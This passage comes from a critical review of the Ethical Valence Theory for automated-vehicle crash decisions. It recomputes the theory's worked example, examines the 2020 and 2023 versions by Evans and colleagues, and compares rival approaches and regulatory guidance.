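1. It lists the actions for which the vehicle's own velocity change stays within the severe threshold.
2. If there are none, it chooses the action with the lowest expected harm to the vehicle's occupants.
3. Otherwise, it chooses from the list the action with the lowest expected harm to the road user with the highest valence.
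4. If several actions tie, it chooses the one with the lowest expected harm to the vehicle's occupants.

For threshold egoism they state only the profile's general rule.

Algorithm 2 finds the action that is best for a single road user, and the valences and the threshold determine who that is. It never compares the harm to one road user with the harm to another.

### The worked example

The automated vehicle carries a child and two adults under 65. It can swerve left into an oncoming Citroën C-Zero with a child and a person over 65 on board, continue straight into a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, the Citroën comes second and the automated vehicle third. Evans and colleagues simulate the situation with the automated vehicle and the Citroën each travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and again at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). They obtain these values, with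 all speeds in metres per second:

| Initial speed | Collision with | Closing speed | Expected harm to vehicle's occupants | Expected harm to Citroën's occupants | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Citroën | 23.1 | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 | Pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 | Wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 | Citroën | 14.87 | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
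| 7.5 | Pedestrian | 5.63 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 | Wall | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

The two moral profiles make opposite choices at each speed:

| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 15 m/s, all three closing speeds exceed the severe thresholds. The altruist vehicle can avoid the pedestrian only through a crash that is severe for its own passengers. It therefore protects its passengers by hitting the pedestrian, which minimizes their expected harm. The egoist vehicle would impose a severe collision on someone with a higher valence if it hit either the pedestrian or the Citroën, so it hits the wall instead of protecting its passengers.

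At 7.5 m/s, the closing speeds for the child pedestrian and the wall fall below the thresholds. The altruist vehicle can now spare the child with tolerable harm to its passengers, so it hits the wall. The egoist vehicle hits the child because the collision no longer counts as severe. This lowers its passengers' expected harm from 4.86 to 1.12 and raises the child's from 0.56 to 4.51.

The egoist's choice at the lower speed depends on a disputed threshold for severe harm to pedestrians. Jurewicz and colleagues, the source of the vehicle thresholds, put it at about 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. By that standard, hitting the child at 5.63 m/s would be severe, so this small change in the threshold would make the egoist choose the wall instead. The lower figure is not clearly better, since the 2015 version rounds it to the nearest 5 km/h and bases it on accidents from the 1960s and 1970s.

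### Recomputing the published figures

The calculation of expected harm inconsistently gives the collision with the Citroën a probability of 0.8 for the vehicle's occupants (0.8 × 8.77 = 7.02) but 0.9 for the Citroën's (0.9 × 16.80 = 15.12). The probabilities should be equal because it is the same crash. The calculation also uses 0.8 for the wall collision, although swerving right is at the other edge of the range. Using 0.9 throughout would raise the expected harm to the vehicle's occupants in both crashes but would not change any of the four choices.

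Dividing each published harm by the corresponding velocity change gives the vulnerability constant. If each occupant weighs 80 kg, the automated vehicle with its occupants weighs 2,345 kg and the Citroën with its occupants weighs 1,225 kg. Their velocity changes in the faster crash are then about 7.93 and 15.17 m/s. The published harms are 8.77 and 16.80, which give a constant of about 1.11 for both vehicles. The pedestrian and wall collisions give the same constant at the higher speed and 1 at the lower speed.

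In the slower crash with the Citroën, the constant is 1 for the automated vehicle's occupants and 1.11 for the Citroën's. The constant therefore varies with each car's own velocity change (5.10 and 9.77 m/s, respectively), although the formula is based on the closing speed, which is the same for both cars.

A constant of 1.11 corresponds to a 10% chance of serious injury, the level that usually defines the threshold. The calculation thus treats the chance as zero below the threshold and 10% at any speed above it, although the actual chance keeps rising with speed. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, an analysis of American crashes, puts a pedestrian's risk of an injury of grade 4 or higher at 25% at 24.9 mph (11.1 m/s) and 50% at 33 mph (14.8 m/s). Interpolating between these figures gives a risk of roughly 45% at the example's 14.1 m/s, which corresponds to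 a constant of about 1.8. Including grade 3 injuries would raise the constant further.

As a result, the published harm to a child hit at 14.1 m/s (15.71) is slightly lower than the harm to passengers who hit a wall at 14.2 m/s (15.80). The EVT assumes that pedestrians often have stronger claims because they are easier to injure, but the constant doesn't reflect this. Correcting the constant wouldn't change the choices in the example, because the profiles never compare the child's harm with the passengers'.

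The two definitions of speed have a larger effect. The article's text tests severity by closing speed, but Algorithm 2 uses the vehicle's own change in velocity. This change is assumed to be zero when the vehicle hits a pedestrian, so hitting a pedestrian always passes the test.

At 15 m/s, Algorithm 2 still chooses to hit the pedestrian, because the vehicle's velocity change in a crash with the Citroën would be 7.93 m/s, just above the threshold of 7.78 m/s. If the closing speed were about 0.5 m/s lower, the velocity change would fall below the threshold and the altruist would hit the Citroën to spare the pedestrian. Two cars approaching head-on at 15 m/s each would close at 30 m/s, but Evans and colleagues use a closing speed of 23.1 m/s without explaining why.

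At 7.5 m/s, the algorithm as printed contradicts the published result. The vehicle's velocity change would be 5.10 m/s against the Citroën and 6.07 m/s against the wall, so both collisions pass the test. Expected harm to the pedestrian is 0.56 in both cases, so the tie-break compares expected harm to the vehicle's own occupants, which is 4.08 for the Citroën and 4.86 for the wall. The altruist vehicle would therefore hit the Citroën.

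The people in the Citroën have a higher valence than the vehicle's passengers, and if the vehicle hit them they would suffer a harm of 10.85, the greatest of anyone in the slower scenario. Algorithm 2 leaves them out because it uses only the harm to the road user with the highest valence and to the vehicle's own occupants. Anyone ranked second has no protection, even when sparing them would do little harm to the passengers. A programmer could fix this by breaking ties in order of valence. The software would then compare the expected harm to the people in the Citroën before the harm to the vehicle's passengers. That expected harm is 9.76 if the vehicle hits the Citroën and zero if it hits the wall, so the software would choose the wall.

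## The authors' later versions and the response of other researchers

In October 2020, the month the EVT article appeared, its authors presented the companion paper at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. De Moura and colleagues kept the planner and the measure of harm but replaced valences, moral profiles and severe thresholds with a comparison of three rules drawn from moral philosophy. They stressed that they "do not advocate a specific ethical approach".

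### Three rules without valences

The contractarian rule, based on John Rawls, starts from the action that spreads expected harm most equally. It then looks for an action that reduces the largest harm without making anyone worse off than under that starting point. The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm. The egalitarian rule minimises a weighted sum:

$$\sum_i \big(h_i(a)-\bar h(a)\big)^2\,h_i(a)$$

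Here *h<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the expected harm to road user *i* from action *a*, and the bar marks the average over all road users. A harm counts for more the further it lies from the average. (The paper calls the weight a variance, but its published totals match the squared difference.)

De Moura and colleagues tested the rules in Webots, a robot simulator. Two pedestrians step into the road in front of the vehicle while a car approaches in the opposite lane, and walls line the outer edges of the pavements. To create a dilemma, the team had to move the oncoming car abruptly within a single time step. The speeds are so low that the vulnerability constant is 1 throughout. Under all three rules the vehicle steers as hard as it can to the same side and ends by hitting a pedestrian:

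| Rule | Speed change chosen | Expected harm to vehicle's occupants | To first pedestrian | To oncoming car's occupants | To second pedestrian | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | None | 0.38 | 4.38 | 0.73 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | Brakes | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Egalitarian | Accelerates | 0.43 | 4.91 | 0.82 | 4.60 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian vehicle's action is better for every road user than either of the other vehicles' actions, so the contractarian and egalitarian rules should prefer it too. By the paper's formulas, its harms are more equal than those of the contractarian choice (a standard deviation of 1.56 against 1.83), and its egalitarian total is 28.1 against 46.05. The figures therefore do not show that utilitarianism is the least harmful of the three theories.

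The other two vehicles did not choose it because the harms calculated for the same combination of braking and steering differ between runs, even though all three vehicles start from the same state. In the contractarian run, that combination hurts no pedestrians and causes a harm of 6.94 in the oncoming car. The difference may arise because the planner passes the harm of later unavoidable crashes back to earlier actions, and the later crash chosen may differ between rules. If so, applying the contractarian rule step by step led to a result that is worse than the utilitarian one under the contractarian rule.

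In the egalitarian run, making the same turn at constant speed would have caused expected harms of 0.39, 4.69, 0.74 and 0, which is better for all four parties than accelerating. The rule favours accelerating because hitting the second pedestrian as well brings the first one's injury closer to the average. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality: a rule for reducing gaps between people can favour making everyone worse off. De Moura and colleagues admit that the egalitarian policy did more damage than the other two and suggest replacing the variance. In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues still square the differences from the average, but mention the absolute difference as an alternative. That measure would have favoured constant speed here, with a total of 16.1 compared with 22.2 for accelerating.

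The planner did less well in simulations of ordinary driving. It looks two seconds ahead in four steps and chooses among 15 actions at each step. Adding a fifth step made the calculation take about 13 times as long, close to the 15-fold increase one would expect. Even with the extra step, the vehicle in one scenario accelerated to avoid a collision and drove onto the pavement. De Moura and colleagues remarked that a human driver might stop and wait for the pedestrians. They also concluded that minimising a quantity is not enough, since some actions may be unjustifiable even when they reduce harm. The team acted on this conclusion in 2023.

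### The 2023 revision

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* begins by denying that machines make moral decisions. Evans and colleagues argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, and that a value such as dignity cannot be reduced to a calculation. This departs from the 2016 plan, which called the vehicle a "modular artificial moral agent". That idea came from Stéphane Chauvier, who is one of the four authors now rejecting what they call the mythology of artificial moral agency. CNPEN had taken a similar position in 2021.

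The authors still think that a machine's behaviour needs ethical limits. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve and serves young men but never old women. It has no concept of age or gender, yet people can rightly object to the discrimination. The example is persuasive whether or not machines understand anything, so the EVT does not depend on the argument about meaning. That argument mainly keeps responsibility with designers, manufacturers and regulators.

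The chapter divides machine ethics into two parts. Structural ethics covers how people design and run a system, including transparency, accountability and privacy. Tactical ethics covers what the system does when people's claims conflict, and aims to match "the moral expectations of the individuals" affected. Public expectations therefore remain the standard, so the chapter faces all the difficulties of the 2020 argument from acceptance.

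#### Valences as weights

Evans and colleagues warn readers not to mistake a valence for a person's popularity in society, which they think the Moral Machine experiment arguably measured. They say valences should account for vulnerability, fairness, liability and similar considerations where physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable decision. Liability is a welcome addition, because the 2020 theory took no account of who had caused the danger. But they still list age groups and genders among the possible criteria, and they still want valences to reflect a population's "common sense". A ranking by age that designers derive from public opinion is hard to distinguish from a ranking by popularity.

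The larger change is that valences now affect ordinary driving. In the 2020 planner, every collision carried the same penalty whoever was involved, and so did coming too close to someone. The new version multiplies both penalties by a weight. For an action without a collision, the reward becomes:

$$R=s_{\text{perf}}+s_{\text{traf}}+\sum_i w_i\,s_{\text{prox},i}$$

The first term rewards progress along the route, the second penalises traffic offences, and the third penalises closeness to each road user *i*, especially when the vehicle and that person are converging. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* depends on how that person's valence compares with the passengers'. The vehicle slows down or keeps a greater distance near someone with a stronger claim than the passengers.

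This partly answers Johannes Himmelreich's objection that the ethical questions about these vehicles arise mostly in mundane situations. It also extends the problem of discrimination to ordinary driving. Because the weight is relative, it falls when the passengers have the stronger claim. Under the 2020 sample ranking, a vehicle would leave a 40-year-old pedestrian less room when it carried a child than when it carried an adult. The German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics may not cover this case, because it concerns unavoidable danger to life, but the pedestrian would still have a fair complaint.

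The new weight also fits poorly with liability, which depends on what someone has just done, such as crossing against a red light. Evans and colleagues specify that the weight does not change over time and depends only on valences.

The chapter adds valences to the companion paper's three rules for dilemmas. The utilitarian version multiplies each road user's expected harm by a weight before adding them up. This comes closer than risk-averse altruism to the idea that a valence strengthens or weakens a claim. If the vehicle must hit either a child at walking pace or an adult at 50 kilometres an hour, it now spares the adult unless the child's weight is at least ten times as large. The two rules also differ in the 2020 worked example. At 15 m/s, the vehicle hits the young pedestrian under risk-averse altruism but the wall under the weighted rule. The unweighted totals at that speed are 23.7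 for hitting the Citroën, 16.7 for the pedestrian and 14.2 for the wall, and any weights that respect the sample ranking leave the wall with the lowest total. The same is true at 7.5 m/s.

The utilitarian version abandons the ban on adding up claims, which Evans and colleagues had valued in 2020. The theory now looks less like a form of contractualism and more like a set of parameters that designers can attach to almost any moral rule. The chapter describes a procedure in which designers would first fit the ethical weights to selected dilemmas and then estimate the remaining parameters from driving data. It does not test the procedure or the new equations in simulation.

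#### Traffic law and bystanders

The contractarian rule of 2023 puts the traffic code ahead of avoiding harm, reversing the 2020 order. Evans and colleagues argue that road users rely on the code to settle conflicting claims in normal conditions, so a person hurt because the vehicle abandoned it could call the decision unfair, or sue. The rule also forbids the vehicle to endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma. The chapter gives the example of a strict ban on driving onto the pavement. The vehicle then chooses, from the remaining actions, the one that minimises the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's harm below a danger threshold. If it cannot keep harms below the threshold, valences determine whose need is greatest.

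Protecting bystanders brings the theory closer to the position of the German ethics commission, whose ninth rule the chapter cites. It also removes many of the decisions the EVT was designed for. In the companion paper's scenario, the walls are beyond the pavements and the oncoming car is in the opposite lane. A vehicle that obeyed both restrictions would have to stay in its lane, where the pedestrians are, and could do little except brake.

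The rule about traffic law can also make the outcome worse. Suppose a vehicle can either hit a child or cross a solid line and scrape an empty parked van. The 2020 principle favours scraping the van, but the contractarian rule of 2023 forbids crossing the line unless the traffic code makes an exception for emergencies. The fairness argument is weak here because the van has no occupants who could object. It is much stronger when the vehicle would cross the line and hit an oncoming car whose driver has kept to her own lane. Evans and colleagues impose the two restrictions only on the contractarian rule, so a designer who chose the utilitarian or egalitarian rule could ignore them.

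### The theses and the missing acceptability results

Two members of the team received doctorates from Sorbonne Université in 2021. Evans's thesis, *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (2021), uses the autonomous vehicle as its case study. The 2023 chapter cites Nelson de Moura's thesis, *Governing Automated Vehicle Behavior*, as the source of the contractarian restrictions.

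According to EDITE, de Moura's plan had included a simulator for studying human reactions and the system for learning from users' decisions. In the meantime, CNPEN advised that vehicles must not keep learning while in use, because their behaviour would become unpredictable. The 2023 chapter is compatible with this advice, since it uses machine learning only to set parameters from existing driving data.

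It is unclear whether the team carried out the game and surveys planned for the project's psychological work. In her summary for the funding agency, Dogan listed end users' judgments of the proposed principles as one of three expected outcomes, but the two 2020 papers and the 2023 chapter report no results from the game or surveys. In 2023 the authors still wrote that empirical studies should "ideally" inform the profiles.

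This gap is serious because the theory's justification depends on public acceptance, and other researchers' surveys do not fill it. The review chapter *Ethical issues concerning automated vehicles and their implications for transport* found that research on acceptance mostly contrasts utilitarian with deontological ethics. Such surveys cannot show whether people would accept a ranking of road users combined with a threshold for severe injury.

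Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used a more suitable method, discrete choice modelling, which infers from people's choices between described options how much each feature matters to them. Designers would need numbers of this kind for the EVT's weights. However, Gros (2025) acknowledges that the sample came from a Dutch university and that written scenarios may be a poor guide to real decisions. The driving simulator that the AVEthics team planned to connect to its game would have addressed the second problem.

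### Reception and rival methods

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 67 citations of the 2020 article in April 2026. Such counts include works that only list an article among others, and few researchers appear to have discussed the theory at length. The fullest treatments come from its own authors, who do not seem to have defended valences or moral profiles against a critic in print. The theory's standing is easier to judge by comparing it with other approaches to the same problem.

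#### Risk in everyday driving

Much recent work no longer focuses on unavoidable crashes. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, object that ethical models often concentrate on rare emergencies and neglect routine decisions such as overtaking a cyclist. They start from the principle that a vehicle's behaviour should follow human reasons, meaning people's values, intentions and expectations.

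Suryana and colleagues' example conflicts with the 2023 chapter, which treats overtaking a cyclist as a case where the vehicle can satisfy everyone. On a narrow road, leaving the cyclist more room may mean crossing a solid line, and staying behind delays the passengers and the traffic behind them. Suryana and colleagues seem right that such cases involve a conflict, though it is often between safety and convenience or law rather than between two people's claims to safety. The 2023 reward function can represent this conflict because it weighs progress, traffic offences and closeness against one another, but it lacks an account of how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth.

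*Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), from the Technical University of Munich, treats the ethics of driving as a matter of distributing risk fairly in traffic. By that standard, the EVT's new term for ordinary driving is crude, because it penalises closeness and closing speed rather than the probability and severity of an injury. Before valences are applied, a cyclist and a lorry at the same distance and closing speed carry the same penalty. The measure of expected harm would distinguish between them, but the vehicle uses it only in dilemmas.

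Evans, the theory's lead author, has also shifted her emphasis. In her July 2025 talk, *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics* (Evans, 2025), she told her audience to "stop talking about the trolley problem" because the field covers more than critical scenarios. She dated the "old school" ethics of automated vehicles to 2014–2020 and the start of a new school to 2022. By those dates, the EVT article belongs to the end of the old school.

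#### Intentions and conduct

Three months before the EVT appeared, the same journal published a rival proposal by the philosopher Veljko Dubljević. He recommends the Agent–Deed–Consequence model, which judges an action by the agent's intention, the deed itself and its outcome. His main worry, according to NC State's *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don't Address*, is that people might exploit a vehicle's programming to do harm. He imagines an empty vehicle that must hit either a car with five people in it or a pedestrian, and asks what the vehicle should do if the five are terrorists who set up the situation.

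Pedestrians could exploit the EVT. In the slower version of its worked example, the car with the risk-averse altruist profile drives into a wall to spare a young pedestrian. It would protect a teenager who steps out as a prank just as it would one who trips, and the passengers would bear the harm in both cases. The Agent–Deed–Consequence model could treat the two differently, but only if the software could recognise a prank in a fraction of a second. That is harder than estimating someone's age, which the EVT already assumes the software can do. A rule about observable conduct, such as whether the pedestrian had a green light, would be more practical, provided the designers let valences change with events.

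#### Whose values, and whose choice

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) criticise existing frameworks for often relying on a single moral theory, and propose a method called augmented utilitarianism. The criticism fits each rule in the companion paper better than it fits the EVT, which has combined welfare, special obligations and public opinion from the beginning. The EVT's difficulty is that it permits so many combinations that it gives designers little guidance in choosing one.

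*Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025) describes a proposal for "conflict-sensitive" vehicles that, like the EVT, uses a hierarchy. The design ranks the values of the people concerned, such as safety and legality, which avoids ranking people by age. It also includes rules for handing control to a human. In the article's example, a driver can swerve towards an oncoming car, hit a dog, or leave the road and perhaps hit trees, a layout much like that of the EVT's worked example. Ranking values does not settle which of two people to protect when the same value is at stake for both, and a handover would come too late in the half-second that the EVT considers.

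The 2023 chapter does not specify who should choose the moral profile and valence criteria, though it treats that choice as a point of human control that people should review as laws and attitudes change. A thesis by Millan Blanquel gives users a larger role. It ranks eight ethical concerns, defined by harm to oneself and harm to others, and adapts the vehicle partly to its user's preferences within legal limits. CNPEN would let users of private vehicles choose only among preset, standardised and certified driving styles, since other road users need to predict what a vehicle will do. The committee had sporty and economical driving in mind, but its reasoning applies more strongly to a setting that determines who gets hurt.

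### Use by manufacturers and regulators

There is no public evidence that a manufacturer has built the EVT into a vehicle or that a regulator has adopted it. However, according to an OECD speaker profile, its lead author, Katherine Evans, works as a consultant and expert on ethical standards for bodies including the engineers' association IEEE and UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules.

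ASN's *Sécurité routière* describes a guidance document on safety ethics for fully autonomous vehicles, which need no human driver under any conditions. The document lists ethical aspects for designers to consider but does not set requirements for the outcome of a decision or recommend a method for reaching it. A manufacturer could follow this guidance using the EVT, a rival approach, or software that does not treat dilemmas as a special case.
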